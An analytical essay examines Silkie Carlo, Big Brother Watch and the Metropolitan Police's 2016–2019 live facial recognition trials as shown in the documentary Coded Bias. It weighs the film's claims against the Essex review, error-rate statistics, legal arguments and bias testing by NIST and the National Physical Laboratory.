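# Silkie Carlo and London police facial recognition in the documentary Coded Bias

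## Who is Silkie Carlo, and what were London's police testing?

*Coded Bias* is a documentary by the American director Shalini Kantayya that premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020. Its central figure is Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who found that much face-analysis software makes more mistakes on women and on people with darker skin. This is an example of algorithmic bias, a system's tendency to make more or worse errors for some groups than for others. Buolamwini tested software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. In London, meanwhile, the main police force, the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), was scanning the faces of people in the street and stopping some of them based on the results. Only a few American police departments, such as Detroit's, were experimenting with facial recognition on live video, according to the film's *Educational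 Discussion Guide* (2020). That is probably why the film went to London, where it follows Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, as she monitors the Met's trials.

### Carlo and her campaign

Carlo worked on state surveillance of communications before she turned to facial recognition. She worked for the official legal defence fund of Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor who leaked documents about mass surveillance in 2013, and co-wrote a handbook on information security for journalists. She then became senior advocacy officer at Liberty, Britain's oldest human rights organisation, where she led a programme on technology and human rights, according to Big Brother Watch's *Our team* page. At Liberty she also launched a legal challenge to the Investigatory Powers Act, the 2016 law that sets out British agencies' surveillance powers.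 She joined Big Brother Watch in January 2018, according to the Centre for Investigative Journalism's *Silkie Carlo* profile. She was still its director in November 2026, when she commented on a private facial recognition firm in Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026).

At Liberty, Carlo had challenged powers that Parliament had debated and written into statute. The Met had been testing live facial recognition on London crowds since August 2016, although no statute expressly authorised the police to use it.

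Within five months of Carlo's arrival, Big Brother Watch published *Face Off*, a report for which it had sent more than fifty freedom of information requests. It launched the report in Parliament on 15 May 2018. Fifteen organisations backed the campaign, and two senior Labour politicians, Diane Abbott and Louise Haigh, were due to speak. In a statement that day, included in Big Brother Watch's *UK police use of facial recognition technology a failure, says report* (2018), Carlo called the technology a "dangerously authoritarian surveillance tool" and warned that police could track and identify people, or misidentify them, wherever they went. The group also said that nearly all the police's matches were wrong, though that figure depends heavily on how one counts. It wanted police to stop using the technology at once. In response, the forces promised "full and overt" evaluations later in the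 year, as Hudson reported in *Flaws in recognition technology could 'change face of policing'* (2018).

A month later the group began its first legal challenge to the Met, with Jenny Jones, a Green member of the House of Lords, as co-claimant. They called on the Home Secretary and the Met's Commissioner to end the use of the cameras, according to *Legal challenge launched over "dangerously authoritarian" facial recognition cameras* (2018), a notice from the group's solicitors, Leigh Day. The public appeal that Civic Space Watch reposted as *Stop the Met Police using authoritarian facial recognition cameras* asked for donations so that the group could go to court if the authorities refused.

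Big Brother Watch also campaigned on the street, where a film crew could follow them. It sent people to the deployments to watch the police, hand out leaflets and talk to passers-by. In a March 2019 interview, Carlo told Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, that the group had attended every deployment since the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival except one. Fussey and Murray, both of the University of Essex, were studying the trials from the police side. Fussey and Murray (2019) broadly confirm her account in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, reporting that Big Brother Watch and Liberty were on the street at almost all the deployments.

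### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition is software that scans the faces of people passing a camera and compares them at once with a list of wanted people. The police prepare that list, the watchlist, beforehand, mostly from custody photographs, and the software converts each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that represents the features of the face. The rest happens in the street:

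1. A camera films the people walking through its field of view, and the software picks out each face in the video.
2. The software converts each face into a template of the same kind.
3. It compares that template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. If a score exceeds a level that the police have chosen, the threshold, the system raises an alert and shows an officer the two pictures side by side.
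5. The officer judges whether they show the same person and, if so, sends colleagues to stop the passer-by.

In the Met's trials, the fourth and fifth steps took place in a control room, usually a van close to the cameras. Officers there were supposed to decide on the balance of probability, the standard of proof in civil cases, and then radio a description to a team on the pavement. That team asked the person for a name and usually for an identity document. If that failed, officers could use a mobile fingerprint scanner, and if the person refused, they could make an arrest and check at the police station. The human step is partly a legal safeguard, because the Data Protection Act 2018 generally forbids the police to make decisions that seriously affect a person by automated means alone. It is also hurried. Fussey and Murray noticed that the closer the street team stood to the cameras, the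 less time officers in the control room had to decide, while a team further off was more likely to lose the person in the crowd.

Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between missing wanted people and raising false alerts (alerts for a person who is not the one on the watchlist). The Met set it at 0.55 in all six deployments that the Essex researchers observed. That score is a degree of resemblance on the software's own scale, not a 55 per cent chance that the two faces belong to one person. Suppose a wanted man walks past and his old custody photograph scores only 0.52 against his present face. The system would miss him at 0.55. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would catch him, but it would also raise an alert for every stranger who scores 0.51 against somebody on the list. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed. Conditions on the day also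 matter, as the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) also notes.

Unlocking a phone with one's face uses similar mathematics, but the phone makes only one comparison, between the face in front of it and the face of its owner, who is holding still and wants it to succeed. A street system compares each passer-by with the whole watchlist. At Romford in January 2019 the list had 2,401 entries, so every stranger had 2,401 chances of resembling someone on it. If each comparison carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of a wrong match (an invented figure), the phone would make a wrong match once in a million attempts and the street system about once in every 416 passers-by. This calculation simplifies real deployments, where crowds and operating hours varied a great deal. Fussey and Murray found no direct relationship between the size of the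 Met's watchlists and the number of alerts.

Police can also search a stored photograph, such as a still from a shop's security camera, against a database of known faces. This also compares one face with many, but the search starts from an incident and a suspect, and nobody has to act on the result within seconds. Big Brother Watch concedes on its *Stop Facial Recognition* page that such searches may have a limited use in investigations under strict regulation. The group objects to live facial recognition because it takes a biometric measurement of everyone who walks past, before there is any reason to suspect them. The Met's answer, according to its documents, was that the system immediately discarded the template of anyone who did not match, kept matches for 30 days, and built no record of people's movements.

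### The trials of 2016 to 2019

The Met made ten deployments, nine in London and one at the docks in Hull, where it helped Humberside Police. The sites included a street festival and a shopping centre. The American digital rights group EFF counts twelve deployments in London, but the Essex figures used here come from the Met's own evaluation team.

| Date | Place | Entries on the watchlist |
| --- | --- | --- |
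| 28–29 August 2016 | Notting Hill Carnival | 266 |
| 27–28 August 2017 | Notting Hill Carnival | 528 |
| 12 November 2017 | Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall | 42 |
| 13–14 June 2018 | Port of Hull | 144 |
| 28 June 2018 | Westfield shopping centre, Stratford | 489 |
| 26 July 2018 | Westfield shopping centre, Stratford | 306 |
| 17 December 2018 | Soho (Cambridge Circus and Leicester Square) | 2,226 |
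| 18 December 2018 | Soho (Leicester Square) | 2,226 |
| 31 January 2019 | Romford town centre | 2,401 |
| 14 February 2019 | Romford town centre | 1,996 |

Notting Hill was a provocative place to begin because its carnival is Britain's biggest African-Caribbean celebration and rights groups were already worried that facial recognition misidentified black people more often, as Big Brother Watch's *“Dangerous and inaccurate” police facial recognition exposed* pointed out. The Met brought in a reportedly more accurate algorithm from the Japanese company NEC before Remembrance Sunday 2017, and better cameras before Romford. The force put the cost of software and hardware at £240,000 and said it had no record of the cost of staff time, according to a Home Office answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*.

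The police did not always limit their watchlists to people wanted for crimes. Big Brother Watch reported that for Remembrance Sunday they used a list of "fixated individuals", people with suspected mental health problems whom no one was seeking to arrest. The Met did not deny this in answering a freedom of information request. Senior officers told the Essex researchers that the Stratford list covered "missing and wanted people", mainly in connection with violence but also for other offences of "local interest". From Soho onwards, the lists were limited to people wanted in relation to violent offences.

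"Wanted" could mean that a court had issued an arrest warrant, or only that the police suspected someone. Some officers told Fussey and Murray that names had also come straight from a database of crime reports, which contains unfiltered statements by victims and witnesses, but others in the Met disputed this. Staff assembled the lists by hand from several databases, sometimes by cropping screenshots of custody photographs. The Soho list was nearly two weeks old when the cameras went on, so it could include people whose cases the courts had already dealt with.

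The Met said every deployment was overt, with leaflets, posters and officers on hand to explain, in a statement that Parikiaki printed in *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Mets trial* (2019). The Essex researchers saw much of this at the later deployments, including officers who explained the technology patiently and at length. But the Met's website on the trials dates from July 2018, when five of the ten deployments were already over. In most places people came into the cameras' view within seconds of reaching the sign, which left little time to read it and turn back. On the morning at Cambridge Circus, they had already walked through the cameras' view, past an unmarked van, before they reached the sign. Avoiding the cameras in Stratford meant an 18-minute detour or paying to go through the Underground station. Big Brother Watch also reported, according to EFF, that at the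 2017 carnival the cameras stood on a van behind an iron sheet, which is hard to reconcile with the Met's claim that every deployment was overt.

These details mattered because the government's own code of practice for surveillance cameras calls for the community's informed consent to overt surveillance. Carlo told the researchers that she could count on one hand the people her group had met who really understood what the system was. Her group was there to oppose the trials, so this is a campaigner's impression, not a survey finding. The Met took different positions from one deployment to the next on how officers should treat people who turned away or covered their faces. At Romford, this issue led to the confrontations for which the London scenes are best known.

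The Met gave both research and ordinary policing as reasons for the trials. It wanted to know how well the system performed in live conditions, what affected that performance and what functions were missing, so that it could decide whether to adopt the technology. In the same documents, it also cited disrupting crime, catching offenders and reassuring communities. These purposes conflict because someone who avoids the camera to opt out of the research may look suspicious to a police officer.

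The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises on policing in the capital, argued that the Met could have measured error rates on volunteers in a simulation first. Berlin had used a watchlist of volunteers. The Met ran a volunteers-only trial in April 2019, after the ten public deployments, but its evaluation team said the setting was too artificial to teach them much about real operations. That objection has some merit, but it supports running a simulation before street trials. Carlo doubted that the street trials were realistic either. She said no force could keep putting twenty officers around a van, and she expected the technology to move to body-worn and mobile cameras. The Met began regular operational use in 2020. Garbett (2026) traces this history in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*.

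### The law the Met relied on

With no specific statute to rely on, the Met based its authority on general laws. The earliest statement of its case that the Essex researchers obtained is a "legal mandate" dated 23 July 2018, also after five deployments. It cites the common law, the Human Rights Act, the Freedom of Information Act, the Protection of Freedoms Act and the Data Protection Act. Most of these regulate how the police use a power they already have, or give the public access to information. Only the common law and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 could supply the power itself. The Act is the weaker candidate, since the section in question is about applying the camera code. Under the common law, the stronger candidate, the police have a duty to protect life and property, preserve order, prevent offences and bring offenders to justice, and may do what serves those ends so long as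 it is not contrary to law.

Facial recognition interferes with the right to private life, and human rights law allows such interference only if it is "in accordance with the law". This requires a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee how the police will use the technology. The Supreme Court had held in 2015, in a case about police records on a protester named Catt, that the common law lets police collect and store information but does not authorise "intrusive methods" of obtaining it. Much therefore depended on whether scanning faces is intrusive. The Met said it was not, because the cameras were in public places and did not meet the definition of intrusive surveillance in the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Fussey and Murray agreed about the definition but thought the Met relied on it too heavily, because a technique can fall outside it and still measure the face of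 everyone on a street. Carlo told them more bluntly that there was "a clear absence of legal basis".

Oversight was also weak. The Met's website named three bodies that monitored and regulated its use of the technology. The Biometrics Commissioner's office told the researchers that its statutory role did not include this. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner said that his code was the only one to cover facial recognition and that it gave him no power to impose sanctions. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, acknowledged concerns about the lack of a specific statutory framework. When the Met finished testing in Romford on 14 February 2019, no British court had yet ruled on whether the common law gave police enough authority to use the technology.

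## What does the film show in London, and what does Carlo argue in it?

Kantayya filmed in London because she could watch the police use facial recognition there. In an interview with *Huck* about *Coded Bias*, she said there was "no way" she could have shot the same scenes in the United States, where police use the technology "in secret, essentially" and no law would have given her access. She got the footage by following Big Brother Watch, and she credited British law, including data protection rules adopted from the European Union, with making that possible.

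The law probably deserves less credit than she gave it, because the Met chose to announce its trials. Fussey and Murray report that the force put out a press release several days before almost every deployment they observed, though only one day before the first at Romford. Officers said in planning meetings that this would give opponents time to organise, and the researchers thought the officers were acting in good faith. So the police helped bring the campaigners and the film crew with them to the van.

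The London scenes also solved a storytelling problem. Kantayya told Mjølkeråen (2020), in *HotDocs Interview*, that people who know an algorithm has treated them unfairly are hard to find. A job applicant rejected by software may never learn why, but a man whom police stop beside a van with cameras on its roof finds out fairly quickly, and an audience can watch it happen. Kantayya called facial recognition the "most primal" way into the subject and used it to lead viewers towards systems that nobody can see.

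### The van and the £90 fine

The London scenes appear in three separate parts of the film. The captions to the version shown on PBS, the American public television network, don't include speakers' names. The person who speaks for Big Brother Watch in the interviews is very probably Carlo, since she is the only member of the group introduced in the film's *Educational Discussion Guide*. In the street scenes, the speaker could be a colleague.

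In the first part, campaigners stand near a green police van and call out to passers-by that police are using facial recognition. One warns that the van will check their faces against "secret watchlists". An interviewee from the group then explains what an alert is and says that 98 per cent of the matches pick out an innocent person. The interviewee adds that the police told an official ethics committee about reports of bias in such algorithms.

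The film then shows officers stopping a man in Romford on 31 January 2019, the first of the Met's two days there. He had covered the lower part of his face and walked past the van. He asks the officers how they would like it if someone grabbed them in the street. When somebody challenges the police to name their suspicion, an officer replies that the man passed clearly marked facial recognition and covered his face, which "gives us grounds to stop him". The officer is told, "No, it doesn't," and the man is given a £90 penalty.

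The scene omits the Met's fuller account. The Independent's *Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera* printed a statement in which the force said that officers had stopped a man who was acting suspiciously, that he then "became aggressive and made threats towards officers", and that they fined him for this. Carlo told the newspaper that a plainclothes officer had followed the man before a group pulled him aside and demanded identification. She said that he handed it over, that the officers became "accusatory and aggressive", and that they fined him for swearing at them.

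About five weeks later, Carlo told Fussey and Murray that the police had "goaded" the man, and that she had not heard the swear word herself. Whether the fine was fair depends largely on what he said to the officers, and her evidence on that is second-hand. After reviewing body-worn camera video, the Met's commanding officers maintained to the researchers that he had been aggressive and abusive. One of the researchers watched unreleased media footage and saw "an escalating confrontation", which fits either account.

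That footage shows an officer photographing the man with a handheld device early in the encounter. The officer mentioned it as he took the picture but didn't ask permission. The police then compared the man's details with the watchlist and found no match. The man was scanned because he had covered his face to avoid a scan, which helps the campaigners more than the argument about swearing does.

Witnesses and reporters also disagree about what he covered his face with. Carlo told The Independent and the Romford Recorder that it was his jumper. Her group called it a jacket in a tweet that day, which The Canary reproduced, and a speaker in the film also calls it a jacket. The Register's *Let's check in with our friends in England and, oh good* (2019) mentions a fleece and a baseball cap. By March, Carlo was describing a scarf in an interview, and Kantayya later did the same. The garment makes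 no difference to the argument, but the scarf may come from another incident. In the same interview, Carlo said police had stopped a young man in Leicester Square for wrapping a scarf round his face against the cold. The Met told the researchers that no such stops had taken place there.

It is unclear whose footage of the fine the film uses. The BBC technology programme *Click* filmed the incident and broadcast it in May 2019, and Big Brother Watch's *Police fine man £90 after stopping him for covering his face* (2019) says the BBC "caught it all on camera". The man's question about being grabbed is nearly identical in the film and in the BBC footage quoted in Thompson's *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial* (2019). Kantayya has said that she saw the London incidents in person, so two crews may have filmed side by side, but she may equally have licensed the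 BBC's footage of the confrontation.

*Click* included more from the police than this scene does. It shows an officer warning the man, "Calm yourself down or you're going in handcuffs." It also interviews Ivan Balhatchet, the Met's lead for covert policing and intelligence, who says senior management thought it would be "neglectful" not to try the technology. Kantayya's scene instead ends with audio from an interview with the group. The group says its "ultimate fear" is live facial recognition on Britain's network of about six million security cameras, and it calls the van "China-style surveillance for the first time in London".

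### The Orwell reading

Carlo returns after a long stretch on American hiring software, credit scoring and health care. Debussy's *Clair de lune* plays while she reads from a worn copy of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the novel that gave her group its name. Mark Baumgarten, who interviewed Kantayya for Cascade PBS's *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance and our Civil Rights* (2021), confirms that Carlo is the reader.

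The passage describes people who habitually assume that someone overhears every sound they make and, except in darkness, watches every movement. Carlo says this was complete fiction when she was younger, but "now it's completely true" because people keep voice assistants at home, their phones can listen, and companies record what they do online. She concludes that knowing we are watched "does change how we allow ourselves to think and develop as humans".

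The argument does not depend on anybody misusing the data. If people behave differently because they might be watched, the harm comes before any stop or arrest, and better software does nothing to reduce it. That makes it her most far-reaching argument, but the scene offers the least evidence for it, since she supports it with a novel and an appeal to common experience. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist who appears in the film, made it more concrete in the discussion with Baumgarten. She said she was grateful to have grown up before the internet, because people need room to do stupid things when they are young and then change.

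"Completely true" is an exaggeration. Orwell's citizens could not switch off the screen on the wall, whereas people choose to buy voice assistants, and the companies that collect the data mostly want to sell them things. Another commentator in the film makes nearly the same objection. She fears the totalitarian model of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* less than a "quiet model", in which powerful organisations measure and nudge people without their noticing. Carlo's argument depends on people feeling watched, but on this view the danger is greatest when they do not.

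### The schoolboy

The Met postponed its second day in Romford to 14 February because snow was forecast. At 4.31 that afternoon the system raised an alert for a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform. The similarity score was 0.56, just above the threshold of 0.55. Five plainclothes officers surrounded the boy about 20 metres from the van and led him by the wrists into a side street. One of the Essex researchers saw this from close by and later reviewed video of it. Fussey and Murray write that the boy was "visibly distressed and clearly intimidated", and a woman shouted at the officers for treating a child this way.

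As the stop ends, a campaigner in the film says that four officers took the boy aside, searched him "very thoroughly", fingerprinted him, and after ten or fifteen minutes said he was not the person they wanted. The campaigner then tells the boy and his friends that the system misidentified him and that the police used this to justify the stop, and gives them the group's contact details. According to Kantayya, the boy had no idea why the police had stopped him. Officers had instructions to tell people they stopped that they had set off an alert in a facial recognition trial. Either the officers left this out or the frightened teenager did not take it in.

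The campaigner on screen is probably not Carlo. Carlo told the Essex researchers that she had "seen the footage" and spoken to the boy's mother, which suggests that she wasn't there. Kantayya told Baumgarten that she was there and caught the moment on camera, so the footage appears to be the film's own.

Whether there were four officers or five matters less than whether they searched the boy. The campaigner in the film, the film's discussion guide and Carlo all say that they did. Kantayya mentions fingerprints, questions and ten minutes' detention, but no search, and Fussey and Murray describe the stop as an identity check. Fingerprinting fits the Met's normal procedure for someone without an identity document, and a 14-year-old may well not have one. A search goes further than an identity check, because its purpose is to find something on the person, not to establish who he is. Carlo's complaint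 depends on the search, since she called facial recognition a "gateway technology" that lets police stop and search people behind a veil of objectivity.

The officers were partly responsible for the mistake, which the film blames on the software. The alert reached the handheld devices on the street and the control room screens at the same time. The officers on the street acted on it immediately, and had already stopped the boy by the time control room staff compared the two pictures and judged that the match was not credible. If the officers had waited for that judgement, they would not have stopped him. Fussey and Murray treat the incident as a clear case of a "presumption in favour of intervention".

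### Carlo's other arguments

The London scenes contain four arguments against the Met's trials, besides the effect of being watched. The first is that the system is usually wrong. The 98 per cent figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, not of all the faces scanned, and a viewer could easily confuse the two.

The second argument concerns biometric data and consent. A speaker for Big Brother Watch says that having a "biometric photo" on a police database is like having one's fingerprints or DNA there, yet police can in effect take and keep anyone's photograph. Foster (2021), reviewing the film for psychologists in *Algorithms of oppression*, identifies this comparison as central to the group's campaign. The comparison conflates two police practices. Police keep custody photographs, and by July 2016 the national police database held more than 19 million, over 16 million of them searchable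 by face. They also scan passers-by, but the Met said that it discarded those facial templates at once. The comparison with stored fingerprints therefore suits the custody photographs much better. A closer parallel for the van that scans passers-by is a fingerprint scanner on the high street, a comparison the group now makes on its campaign page.

The group has a stronger case on consent itself. Fussey and Murray argue that consent is meaningful only if people know what they are agreeing to, have a real alternative, and can refuse without penalty. People in Romford did have an alternative, since they could avoid the cameras by crossing the street. But police stopped, photographed and fined the man who refused by covering his face. The police could point to public support, which may help to justify a policy but does not amount to consent from the person in front of the camera. In a London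 Policing Ethics Panel survey of 1,092 people, 57 per cent found police use of the technology acceptable, though only 45 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 did.

The third argument is legal. In the film, the group says that police began using the technology in "complete absence of a legal basis, a legal framework, any oversight". This goes too far, because the Met did cite a legal basis, though a general and contestable one. Carlo and Shaun Thompson, whom the system had misidentified, later challenged the Met's use of the technology in the High Court and lost. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case* that the judges addressed only the legal issues put to them.

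Her fourth argument is that the police treat avoiding the cameras as suspicious. Before Romford, the Met had said that people who declined a scan would "not necessarily be viewed as suspicious", but its briefings to officers were less clear. At Stratford, it told them that turning back was not in itself a sign of guilt, and then that doing so showed the cameras were disrupting crime. In Soho, it told them to consider stopping people who deliberately avoided the cameras, and at Romford it told them to use their judgement.

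The police can defend such stops with another case from the day of the fine. An officer stopped a person who had hidden their face, checked them with a handheld device and found that they were wanted for a serious offence. Avoiding the cameras can therefore be a sign that someone is wanted. But the other three people arrested that day after avoiding the cameras were arrested for drug offences, although the Met had justified the operation by violent crime. Fussey and Murray also object on principle that if refusing a scan is grounds for a stop, nobody can freely refuse. Carlo made a similar point to The Independent about the fined man: "I think he was exercising his rights."

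### How the film joins London to Buolamwini and China

Kantayya cuts to the Romford van right after Buolamwini's discovery that face-analysis software works worse on darker faces and a warning by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil about blind faith in big data. This order makes it look as if the police are using that flawed software on the street, but the link is looser, because Buolamwini had tested different companies' products on a different task.

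The film claims that facial recognition is biased and that it would threaten liberty even if it worked perfectly. Both claims appear within the first minutes in London. Right after the remark about bias, someone at the van says that even a perfectly accurate system is "still not something that we want on the streets". Buolamwini later makes the same point about her own work, saying that if software classifies her perfectly, "that just enables surveillance".

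Each incident relates to a different one of these claims. Police stopped the schoolboy because of a software error. His stop shows what such an error does to a child, but one case cannot show that the system made more errors with Black faces. The man's fine had nothing to do with accuracy, because he was not on the watchlist and no alert led to his stop.

The claims are consistent but lead to different remedies. Better software would address bias, but it would also make surveillance more effective. Baumgarten asked Kantayya whether perfecting the technology would just create a more efficient tool of oppression, and she replied, "I think you're right about that." Carlo's group avoids this problem by calling for an end to live facial recognition.

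The film uses China to show where this might lead. It describes a Chinese "social credit" system that scores citizens on their behaviour and that of their friends. A young woman there approves of the system because the scores save her the trouble of working out whom to trust. Kantayya told Huck that she meant this as an episode of *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology gone wrong, inside a documentary. A commentator then says that Americans are scored all the time too, and that the key difference is that "China's transparent about it", before the film cuts to the schoolboy in Romford.

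The cut between London and China is weaker as an argument than it feels. The Met had run ten deployments in two and a half years, with at most about 2,400 entries on a watchlist, and it gave nobody a score. Carlo's fear that facial recognition will spread across the whole camera network is a forecast, and the Chinese scenes illustrate it but are not evidence that it will happen. Kantayya's own comparison also puts Britain in a different group from China. She told Parker, in *I Have Never Seen Power Like This Before*, that she wanted to contrast three approaches: Europe, where regulation treats data rights as human rights, the largely unregulated United States, and authoritarian China.

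After the scene with the schoolboy, the film shows Big Brother Watch and Jenny Jones preparing their legal challenge. Jones recalls learning, after a request she made in about 2012, that the police had listed her as a domestic extremist while it was her job as a politician to hold them to account. Moments later, another speaker praises Britain's data protection law, the GDPR, as a "bulwark" against the misuse of information. But in the first London scenes, a speaker for Big Brother Watch said that the police had no legal framework for facial recognition. Both speakers have a point, because the GDPR does not cover policing, which comes under separate rules in the Data Protection Act 2018, but the film does not explain this.

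The film then returns to America, where Buolamwini testifies before Congress about the dangers of facial recognition. She cites a report by Carlo's group, Big Brother Watch, according to which the technology had misidentified more than 2,400 innocent people.

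## How far does the evidence support her case?

The 2,400 people in Buolamwini's testimony came from Wales. Big Brother Watch reported in *Face Off* in May 2018 that South Wales Police, who were also testing the technology, had kept all the wrongly matched people's photographs for a year. The group's 98 per cent figure for London, which appears in the film, comes from far fewer cases. The Met's system had raised 104 alerts at three events, and 102 were false.

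The figure of 98 per cent was correct when Big Brother Watch published it, but it was out of date by the film's premiere. The two Notting Hill carnivals accounted for 96 of the 102 false alerts, and the Met changed its algorithm after the second. A later Big Brother Watch table of deployments lists 46 alerts for 2018 and 2019, of which 38 (83 per cent) were false. For the trials as a whole, the share of false alerts is 93 per cent. On the group's way of counting, the system was still wrong far more often than right.

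Carlo went further in a 2018 statement printed by The Herald, saying that people had to "produce ID to prove their innocence" because police were "wrongly identifying thousands of innocent citizens as criminals". This conflates alerts with stops. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the system wrongly flagged 95 people at the 2017 carnival, and that officers took aside and questioned at least five people there. The same article contains a better argument for her side, which is that the Met's first three deployments led to no arrests because neither of the two people the system correctly recognised was a wanted criminal.

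### Two ways of counting errors

The Met preferred an error rate of about 0.1 per cent, which *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) gives as the average over four deployments of the older software. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, carried out that test for the police. The Met divided false alerts by all faces scanned, while Big Brother Watch divided them by all alerts, so both sides could be right.

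In an invented example, ten thousand people walk past a camera, and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system finds seven of the ten and also flags ten people who are not on the list. The false alert rate is 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1 per cent, but 10 of the system's 17 alerts, or 59 per cent, are wrong.

The gap depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. In every row of the table below, the software finds 70 per cent of wanted people and wrongly flags ten people who are not wanted.

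| Wanted people among 10,000 | Wanted people found | False alerts | False alert rate | Share of alerts that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 on average | 10 | 0.1% | 93% |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 0.1% | 59% |
| 100 | 70 | 10 | 0.1% | 12.5% |

The false alert rate measures how likely the system is to flag a passer-by by mistake. Carlo's complaint is about stops, and the share of alerts that are wrong is a better measure for that because it shows how far an officer can rely on an alert as a reason to stop somebody. Big Brother Watch points out that if a deployment scanned 100,000 people and raised 17 alerts, all of them wrong, police could still report an error rate of 0.017 per cent. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised seven false alerts and one correct one, which is an error rate of 0.08 per cent on the Met's measure and 87.5 per cent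 on the group's.

The group's measure also has a weakness. If no wanted person walks past all day, a single false alert means that 100 per cent of alerts were wrong, however good the software is. Neither measure counts the wanted people whom the system misses.

### The Essex review

Fussey watched the last six deployments in full, mostly from the control room, and attended the briefings and debriefings. Murray led the legal analysis of the Met's documents. They agreed the basic numbers with the Met's evaluation team, so that any disagreement would be about how to interpret them. Fussey and Murray had outside research funding, although Big Brother Watch has described the review as commissioned by the Met.

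They counted 46 alerts and set aside four, which either came before a street team was in place or repeated an earlier match. Of the remaining 42, officers rejected 16 after comparing the pictures. They tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four in the crowd and checked the identity of 22. The system had matched eight of them correctly and 14 incorrectly.

Eight out of 42 is 19 per cent, which became the best-known number in the review. Black (2019), in *The Met’s ‘dangerous experimentation’ with facial recognition technology is causing ‘significant concerns’*, wrote that the Met's tests "wrongly identify four out of five people". The results do not establish this, because nobody checked the other 20 alerts. The system was wrong 81 per cent of the time if all 20 were wrong, and 33 per cent if all 20 were right. The true rate is probably nearer 81 per cent, since officers rejected several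 alerts because the two pictures showed people of different sexes or ethnicities. But a rejected alert can still be correct. On the second day in Romford, control room staff dismissed an alert as not credible, but officers on the street stopped the person anyway and found that it was the person on the watchlist.

That episode is the reverse of the schoolboy's stop, where the control room was right and the street team was wrong. Fussey and Murray concluded that officers' judgement of the matches was "extremely unreliable". Officers thought 26 alerts were good enough to act on, but only eight were correct. This weakens one of the Met's main assurances, that a human checks every alert.

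The scores in the review suggest that a higher threshold would have helped more than better-trained officers. Fussey and Murray list the similarity score behind each alert in Soho and Romford, including nine that led to mistaken stops and eight that led to correct ones. If the Met had set the threshold at 0.60 instead of 0.55, it would have avoided eight of the nine mistaken stops, including the schoolboy's, and lost two of the eight correct ones. Seventeen stops are too few to choose a threshold by, but the Met has since raised its own.

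The review found it "highly possible" that a court would hold the trials unlawful. The general powers the Met cited were probably too vague, especially without published guidance on how it would use the cameras. The Met also had not shown that the trials were "necessary in a democratic society", the human rights test of whether an interference meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to it. It had not properly considered alternatives or said how serious an offence had to be to put someone on the watchlist. These findings support Carlo's legal case, though in milder terms than hers. They apply only to the trials, not to the later policy that the High Court upheld. The Met read a draft of the review and chose not to use its right of reply.

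### Does Buolamwini's finding apply to police software?

Buolamwini's best-known study, *Gender Shades* (2018), which she wrote with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female, not programs that match faces. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by gender and skin tone, and ran them through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

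*Gender Shades* was a good reason to test police software for bias. But it measured how accurately software guesses gender, and software that does this badly can still match faces well. Its error rates therefore don't show how often the software in the police van in Romford made mistakes.

The American standards body NIST tested face matching directly in 2019, using 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs. When the software compared one face with one other, many of the algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. When it searched a list of American police photographs, Black women had the highest rates of false matches. But some algorithms had no such gap, and those with the most equal results across groups were also among the most accurate. Carlo's group was therefore right that such software could be biased, but the size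 of the bias depended on the product. British police concluded from NIST's testing that theirs was "a high performing algorithm", according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). However, NIST had used still photographs, which are easier to match than faces in a moving crowd.

The National Physical Laboratory's test came much closer to what the Met does. In the summer of 2022, Mansfield sent 405 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies and some police cadets, through the crowds at four deployments in London and one in Cardiff. He later ran the video through the version of NEC's software the police were using. To produce enough errors to study, he used a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The volunteers walked past the cameras about 4,000 times. White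 people made 45 per cent of these passes, Black people 29 per cent and Asian people 26 per cent.

| Threshold | Share of passes where the system found the volunteer | Black volunteers falsely matched | Asian volunteers falsely matched | White volunteers falsely matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.56 | 94% | 22 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
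| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a match threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched far more Black volunteers than chance would explain. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference at 0.60 and above, judged the system fair at those thresholds, and recommended that police use them. But at 0.60, with slightly looser settings for detecting faces, which raised the share found to 89 per cent, the software falsely matched only seven volunteers. Three were Black, four were Asian and none was White. Seven is too few to demonstrate a bias or rule one out.

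The police often cite Mansfield's test for a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000. He estimated that rate from twelve false alerts, scaling the result down from the much larger watchlist he used to one of 10,000 people.

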